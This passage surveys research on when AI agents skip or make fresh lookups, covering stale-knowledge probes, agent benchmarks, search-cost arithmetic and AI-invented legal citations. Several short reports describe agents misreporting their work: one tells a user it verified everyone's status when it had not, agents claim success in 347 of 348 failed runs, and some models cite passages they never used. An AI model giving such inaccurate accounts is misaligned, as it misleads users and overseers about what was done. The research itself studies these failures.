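The team's detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations h at the start of the model's answer and computes

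chance that the fact has changed = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researchers tested the probe on facts that were not in its training data. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5. Across six models, the probe scored between 0.83 and 0.95. Methods that rely on the model's confidence, or on internal signs of whether an answer is correct, averaged between 0.49 and 0.57.

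Those low scores slightly understate how useful confidence is. The unchanged facts in the test include many that the models got wrong, and a model tends to be unsure of those too. The models were, on average, less certain of stale recalls than of correct answers. Still, flagging answers above the 80th percentile of uncertainty missed 55% of stale recalls. Of all stale recalls, 31% were more confident than the median correct answer, compared with the 50% expected if confidence were unrelated to staleness.

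These numbers also don't cover the most dangerous case, where the model learned the right answer, as it did with Wolf, and the answer changed after training ended. The study's stale recalls were already out of date by then, so the model had partly failed to learn those facts. The study doesn't report confidence separately for answers that became outdated later.

A model from 2022 can't contain the news that a governor left office in 2023, so a probe that detects this change must respond to things that tend to go with change, such as how far the year in the question lies beyond the model's data. The researchers tried to limit this by testing only on years after the cutoff, but a question about 2026 is still more likely to involve a change than one about 2023. This may partly explain why the probe did best on Llama-2, which has the earliest cutoff, and worse on the three models with the latest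 cutoffs.

The researchers' strongest evidence against this explanation comes from giving two models identical questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs. The older model's probe gave the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model's probe was trained on that model's own labels, so the probes could disagree even if both responded mainly to the year.

A probe that only estimates the risk of change would still be useful, because the lookup rule depends on that risk. The models seem to make little use of the signal, since none of 300 answers changed when the researchers removed a related direction from Llama-2's activations. A developer would therefore have to read the signal and trigger the search from outside the model. It is also uncertain whether the method works on larger models or other kinds of fact, since the researchers tested six models with 2 to 9 billion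 parameters on four types of question, chosen because their answers change often.

### Looking something up again

An agent faces the same decision about anything it found earlier in a conversation, with the date of the last lookup replacing the knowledge cutoff. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduces TicToc, a test built from 76 scenarios ranging from published regulations to stock prices. In each conversation, the agent has already called a tool, and after a gap the user asks something that the earlier result could answer. The gap ranges from seconds to hours for stock prices and from minutes to months for regulations. At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept only the cases with a clear preference.

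Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on cases that called for a new lookup and its accuracy on cases that didn't. An agent that always searched, or never did, would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Most models responded to the timestamps by calling tools more often, whether or not people thought a new lookup was needed. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when a similar amount of time had passed, so they may have been relying on the number of messages rather than the elapsed time.

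A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 considerably, but did little for most others. Training five small models on people's choices produced large gains, even in scenarios left out of the training, so developers can probably fix the weakness. But the test measures agreement with human judgement, and the annotators didn't know whether the information had really changed or what a call would cost.

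The closest later test to TicToc is *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers newer models but is not a rerun. In its conversations, a user books, for example, a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. The four models that showed their reasoning called a clock tool in 94% of cases where the prompt didn't give the date. Yet 120 of their 346 answers treated the booked event as still to come. In 116 of those, the model had already written in its reasoning that the date had passed.

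DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this contradictory error in 58 of 87 answers, and the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84. The saved notes may have encouraged the error, because they included a plan to rest tonight and continue tomorrow, which a model could copy.

Agents also have trouble with information that expires. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with items such as temporary web links and login tokens. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 77.8%. That score also counts errors in copying the items, so it doesn't measure trouble with expiry alone.

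When Su and colleagues added a note that gave both dates and stated whether the appointment had passed, the number of answers that treated it as upcoming fell from 73 to zero across 123 matched cases. Cheng and colleagues had also done the arithmetic for the model, by stating how much time had passed since the last message, but that improved scores by at most four points. This is probably because the task still required judging whether the information would have changed in that time, whereas an appointment has either passed or not.

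## Tasks in which a skipped lookup does harm

Many requests depend on facts that the user never mentions. Someone who asks for a five-day itinerary in Normandy assumes that the places in it will be open. An agent has to notice which facts its answer relies on before it can decide whether to search. Sorting questions into classes such as fixed and fast-changing isn't enough, because the request itself has no rate of change.

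### Direct and indirect questions about the same event

Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi built *BlindToChange*, published in October 2026, to test whether agents do this. Their opening example is the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and found the closure when they asked whether the museum would be open, but when they asked for an itinerary, it suggested the museum as an afternoon stop without checking.

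The whole benchmark consists of such pairs. Let A(q; K) be the set of valid answers to a question q, given the state of the world K. A question can test whether an agent has noticed an event if

A(q; K_old) ≠ A(q; K_new)

A direct question asks whether the old or the new fact holds. Any other question that satisfies the condition is indirect. The direct question is a control, because an agent that answers it correctly can evidently find the news when it looks.

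The events are 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office, taken from Wikidata and dated February to June 2026, after every published knowledge cutoff for the models. For example, Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist, died on 5 March. The direct question is whether he is alive. In the indirect question, a user compiling an anthology on the history of programming languages wants veteran British computer scientists who could write a new foreword. In another example, Anne Hidalgo has left office as mayor of Paris, and a user wants mayors of major European capitals to sign a pledge on behalf of their cities.

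An agent might leave Hoare off the list by chance. To rule this out, the researchers had a model write five indirect requests for each event and gave every request to each agent three times with search switched off. They kept a request only if the agent recommended the affected person all three times, so an agent that never searched should score close to zero. For each agent, they then drew 200 of the remaining requests of each kind, or fewer if not enough remained. A response fails if it proposes a dead person for future work or treats a former official as still in office. Other mentions of the person are allowed.

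This filter makes the scores easy to interpret, but it discards most of the requests. Of the 10,390 requests about deaths, 935 remained for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3,092 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores therefore measure how often an agent corrects a recommendation it would otherwise get wrong. The share of ordinary users who receive such a recommendation must be much smaller.

### How far accuracy fell

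The researchers tested eight models at low and high reasoning effort. Six ran in their providers' own set-ups, with the search tools that customers use. All eight ran in a set-up with the same search tool. The table gives the median drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from direct to indirect questions.

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, providers' own set-ups | 40.5 | 27.5 |
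| Deaths, shared set-up | 42.5 | 21.8 |
| Ends of office, providers' own set-ups | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Ends of office, shared set-up | 13.0 | 8.2 |

Finding the news was rarely the problem. At high effort, agents answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly in every case but one. (Qwen3.7-Max, in its own set-up at low effort, actually did worse on the direct questions, with 21% against 30%, so there it seems to have had trouble finding deaths at all.)

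The shared set-up included the date, the model's knowledge cutoff and an instruction to search if a fact might have changed since the cutoff. Claude Opus 4.7 still made no search on 68% of the requests about deaths at low effort and 23% at high effort, and its scores of 26.5% and 60.0% were the lowest of any model at each level. When it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time at low effort and 78% at high effort, close to the other models' median of 82%.

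However, Claude chose when to search, so it may have searched on the requests where a change was easier to suspect. The comparison between effort levels is better evidence because the requests were the same. Across seven models, higher effort reduced failures without a relevant search by an average of 28.9 points and raised accuracy by 28.1 points. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5%. A model can evidently go from poor to very good on this test by searching more, and models released since then may already do so by default. But a developer who chooses the low-effort setting because it looks efficient on a static benchmark would not see the drop in accuracy on requests like these.

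### Searches that check the wrong thing

For 13 of the 15 combinations of model and effort in the shared set-up, the agent ran no query that could have revealed the death in at least 75% of the failures on deaths. Some of these agents had searched quite a lot. Qwen3.7-Max was asked for veteran British artists, known for iPad landscapes, who might accept a commission. It ran four searches about iPad art, one of which named David Hockney, and then recommended Hockney, who had died on 11 June 2026.

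DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to check on Ed Iskenderian, a pioneer of hot-rod engines who died in February 2026, but its query included "alive 2025" and the results described his birthdays. The model told the user that it had verified everyone's current status. Qwen3.7-Max retrieved a page stating that Viktor Orbán was Hungary's prime minister until 2026, but still listed him as prime minister. A tester reading the logs therefore needs to check the wording of each query and how the agent used the results.

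Agents also miss unstated requirements in tasks that don't involve news. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and the agent should first check that backups exist. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. This figure is low partly because the researchers discarded tasks that all the leading models passed. But in many of the partial failures, the agent acted without checking available information, such as the user's calendar.

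*MapSatisfyBench* (2026) similarly found that map agents handled stated requests well but often missed preferences they could have found in the user's history. Even leading models struggled with the travel and shopping tasks in *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which required agents to seek out information themselves.

### Why agents missed deaths more often than ends of office

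The drop was larger for deaths than for ends of office in 23 of 27 comparisons. *BlindToChange* suggests that models expect officeholders to change, and so are more inclined to check who holds an office. The logs support this explanation, since failures without a relevant search accounted for all of the additional failures on deaths in 14 of the 15 combinations. The wording may also have contributed. Requests about offices ask for someone with authority today, and some published examples contain the word "current", which could trigger a search by itself.

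Checking officeholders first leads to bad decisions in this test, though it seems sensible if only change rate matters, since offices change hands regularly and a person dies only once. Suppose a lookup costs one cent and is 99% reliable, as it nearly was on the direct questions, and a year has passed since the cutoff. As before, the model had the right answer at its cutoff with probability 0.98. A man in his early nineties has roughly a one-in-five chance of dying within a year, so the agent should check whenever an error costs more than about five cents. For someone of 60, whose risk is about 1%, the threshold is 50 cents.

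The 60-year-old's status is only about a tenth as likely to change as the name of the officeholder in the earlier examples. An agent should still check it before a user sends an invitation, because the embarrassment of writing to someone who has died is far worse than spending 50 cents on a lookup, and the letter may hurt the family. If the user only wants to know who influenced the design of programming languages, the death doesn't change the answer.

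### Questions about public services

People who ask about benefits, permits or taxes usually intend to act on the answer. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on 576 web pages of public bodies in Canada, the United States and Australia. One asks how to obtain a national criminal history check in Australia. Each question has eight options, and a response is correct only if it selects all the right options and no others.

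Ten models took the test with an optional search tool. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions, on which Gemini scored 77.3%.

Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of the questions, while DeepSeek V3.2 and two Claude models searched on at least 99%. Most of the others searched far more often on local questions than on national ones. GPT-5.2 Chat, for instance, searched on 19.1% of federal questions and 81.1% of municipal ones. Searching more on local questions is a reasonable way to fill gaps in memory, since models have probably read less about any one city's services, but it is a less reasonable way to keep up with changes, because national governments also revise fees and eligibility rules.

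To find out why answers were wrong, Liu and colleagues gave each model the right page, switched search off and asked again. If the model then answered correctly and had not searched the first time, they attributed the failure to the missing search. Missing searches accounted for 34.5% of a model's failures on average. In another 37.6%, the model had searched but had not found the right page.

Forcing agents to search every time would fix fewer than 34.5% of the failures, because some of the new searches would also miss the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 searched on nearly every question and still had the lowest score, 45.5%. The study shows that skipping lookups reduced accuracy on questions with practical consequences. It doesn't separate answers that had gone out of date from answers the model had never learned, so it can't show how much of the harm came from outdated answers.

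### A measure of selective skipping

Liu and colleagues also propose a measure of how well a model chooses which lookups to skip:

Δ_skip = a_skip − a_closed

Here a_skip is the model's accuracy on the questions where it chose not to search, and a_closed is its closed-book accuracy on all the questions. A positive value suggests that the model skips lookups on questions that are easier for it. Six of the seven models with enough unsearched questions had positive values, the highest being +12.9 for Mistral Large 3. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash:

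| | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions searched | 69.8% | 13.5% |
| Accuracy on unsearched questions | 68.4% | 62.8% |
| Closed-book accuracy on all questions | 60.4% | 66.5% |
| Δ_skip, in points | +8.0 | −3.7 |
| Overall accuracy with search available | 72.9% | 62.4% |

Suppose that removing the search tool makes no difference on questions where the model wouldn't have used it. If σ is the share of questions searched and b is the closed-book accuracy on those questions, the measure becomes

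Δ_skip = σ·(a_skip − b)

For GPT-5.4, this gives b ≈ 57%. With search, its accuracy on the same questions works out to about 75%, so it mostly searched where it knew less, and searching helped.

For Gemini 3 Flash, b would have to be about 90%. That is hard to believe, because three-quarters of its searches were on local questions, which models tend to know least about. More likely, the assumption fails, and offering this model a search tool made its answers worse even when it didn't search. Earlier experiments with unneeded tools found similar effects. Gemini 3 Flash also scored about four points lower overall with the tool available than without it. Its negative value is therefore weak evidence that it chose the wrong questions to search.

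A model's search rate also limits its score under this formula. Gemini 3 Flash, with σ at 13.5% and a_skip at 62.8%, could not have scored above +8.5 even if it had known none of the answers it looked up. Liu and colleagues intend the measure for comparing models, but it can understate how well a model decides when to search if the model seldom searches.

A more basic limit is that an easy question can have a stale answer. Suppose an agent skips the lookup on half the questions, all of them about rules it learned perfectly, but a fifth of those rules have changed since its cutoff. It gets 80% of these questions right. On the other half, its memory is right 40% of the time, so its closed-book accuracy is 60% and its Δ_skip is +20, higher than that of any model in the study. Yet every error on the skipped questions is a stale answer that a lookup could have corrected. If the benchmark labelled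 the questions whose answers had changed, a tester could find the problem by looking only at those, as in the earlier example of two agents with the same static score.

### Decisions that the user carries out later

An agent can check everything before it answers and still send the user to a closed restaurant. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) describes a user who asks at 13:05 for somewhere to have dinner at 20:30. The assistant picks the best-rated place within walking distance. At 18:40, the grid operator announces emergency works at a substation from 19:50. The notice doesn't mention the restaurant, but the substation supplies the restaurant's district.

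Their analysis gives each decision six times: when someone wrote the evidence, when the agent last verified it, when the agent decided, the last moment at which the user can change the plan, when the user acts, and when the outcome is known. Three of these determine whether a fact will still hold. Let t_v be the time of verification, t_d the time of the decision and t_a the time of the action. If the fact changes at a steady rate λ, the chance that it still holds when the user acts is

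exp(−λ·(t_d − t_v)) · exp(−λ·(t_a − t_d))

This is the formula for s from the lookup rule, split at the moment of the decision. For an answer from memory, t_v is roughly the knowledge cutoff. A lookup moves t_v up to t_d, which makes the first factor 1 but doesn't change the second. The chance therefore can't exceed exp(−λ·(t_a − t_d)), however fresh the evidence is. Merimi and colleagues call this limit the freshness ceiling.

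When a plan depends on several independent facts, the rates at which they change add up. Suppose an agent plans a trip to five sights three months ahead, and each sight closes unexpectedly about once a decade. If the agent plans from memory a year after its cutoff, the chance that none has closed by the time of the visit is exp(−0.5 × 1.25), or 54%. Checking all five while planning raises this to exp(−0.5 × 0.25), or 88%. To reduce the remaining 12% risk, someone has to check again shortly before the trip.

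Merimi and colleagues tested several ways of passing later news to an agent, using fictional decisions and notices. In one test, the news could refer to a choice indirectly. Half of the decisions in that test needed to change, so an agent that received no news was right 50% of the time. Models switched in at least 90% of cases once the decisive notice reached them, so the main problem was getting it to them. One method had Claude Sonnet 4.6 list, at the time of each decision, the events that would spoil the plan, including trouble with suppliers such as a substation. A program then matched incoming notices against the list, and Claude's accuracy rose to 91.4%.

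With the same lists, a smaller model, Ministral 8B, reached only 61.7%, because it also abandoned plans that were still good. When given only the related notices, it switched plans every time a disruption was due to end before the user's activity began. News is messier than these notices outside the test, and plans have more than two options, so the percentages may differ in practice, but the ceiling depends on little more than a steady rate of change. A benchmark that grades an answer as soon as the agent gives it can't give credit for a check made just before dinner.

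### Tasks the agent has done before

An agent that handles the same job repeatedly may stop looking up how to do it. In one test in *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent schedules a meeting through a calendar service and enters the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests" without announcing the change. The agent's next request still uses the old name. The service accepts it but stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that all went well.

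The researchers tested six models after a similar task on the current version of a service, after one on another version, and with no earlier task. The models could always find the documentation with one search, but in some tests it didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. In those tests, the models succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with experience of the current version, and 23% with out-of-date experience.

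With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26–49% because they rarely consulted the documentation. Experienced agents searched it before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. Agents reported success at the end of 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation.

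The services were small and artificial, and the models ran in a very simple agent program, so better-designed products may perform better. But a few successes with the old method were enough to make these agents skip the lookup, even though no one had penalised them for searching.

### When the user needs a source

Some users, such as lawyers and journalists, need a source they can show to someone else. An answer from memory is incomplete for them, even if it is right and the fact will never change. The source may be worth far more to them than the time and compute a search takes.

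Skipping a lookup can do harm in court filings. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. An early entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and cited precedents that did not exist. The database had an estimated 712 decisions by December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, according to the company Vaquill.

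Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the database also covers real cases that a later court had overturned. Looking up only the case name might not catch that error, because the lawyer would find a real judgment. The counts don't show how many filings came from tools that could search, and they include only errors that a court noticed.

References written from memory are probably least reliable for recent work. *GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for computer science references, and the share of invented ones rose with the year of publication, reaching 98.75% for 2025. When asked to judge whether 100 references were valid, with search switched on, the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

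Agents that do search also produce bad references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that ten models invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of the web addresses they cited. A research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, even though it had one of the best quality scores on the benchmark that supplied the questions.

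An agent can also cite a real page that it didn't use. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, studied cases where models write the answer first and then cite whichever retrieved passage looks close enough. On questions based on Wikipedia, this happened with roughly one citation in seven. Three agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better than the model they started from, as one would expect, since that reward doesn't depend on whether the citation is honest.

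For questions about public services, the quality of the source also matters. In CIVI, official government sites made up 63% to 71% of the pages a model cited on the average question. A claimant appealing a decision would want the official page, even if a news article gives the same rule.

### Can an agent afford to check every assumption?

The most obvious remedy is to tell agents to verify everything their answers rely on. *BlindToChange* expects this to help but raises a serious objection. An answer that recommends a speaker doesn't state that the speaker is alive, so the agent would first have to list its assumptions and then check each one for every candidate. Whenever a candidate failed, the agent would have to find and check a replacement.

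Replacing candidates that fail adds fairly few checks. If each candidate has a chance h of failing, filling n places takes n/(1 − h) checks on average. For five places and a 20% failure rate, that is 6.25 checks instead of five. Long lists of assumptions add more checks than replacements do, and so do requests where nothing has changed.

GPT-5.4's results give a rough idea of what searching costs. On a set of requests shared by five models, all about someone who had died, it scored 26.0% at low effort and 90.5% at high effort, where it typically made 16 searches. At one cent per search, avoiding each bad recommendation would cost about 25 cents, excluding the cost of the extra text. If only one request in a hundred were about someone who had died, each avoided error would cost about $25. That is a fair price before sending formal invitations, but too much to satisfy idle curiosity.

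The researchers' answer is to check selectively, giving priority to assumptions that are likely to be out of date and that matter a great deal to the answer. In terms of the lookup rule, if p is the chance that an assumption has become false and d is the chance that this would spoil the answer, a reliable lookup is worth making when

p·d·L > c

Searching once for each of five possible speakers to check whether they are still alive would cost five cents. If that worked as well as GPT-5.4's 16 searches, the cost per avoided error would fall from $25 to about $8. The researchers suggest training agents to make this trade-off, but they haven't tested it.

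Telling agents to check may not be enough. Xu and colleagues found that every agent searched when a reminder to read the documentation was placed next to the user's request. In the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions, the same reminder lowered success on the final task from 46% to 29%, and agents followed it in the earlier task but almost never in the final one. Agents also skip important checks when their budget is tight. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing an outdated constraint. Agents allowed two of six possible checks rarely looked at the record that would have exposed the error, but those allowed four did so in 88.7% of cases.

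*BlindToChange* also recommends updating models more often. Developers would pay for each update once, instead of paying for a search on every request, and a model that had read about an upcoming election might be more inclined to check who won. Updates could also help with changes that an agent would not think to look for. For example, an agent planning a safari may confirm that a wildlife reserve is open and recommend it, without learning that a drought has driven the animals away.
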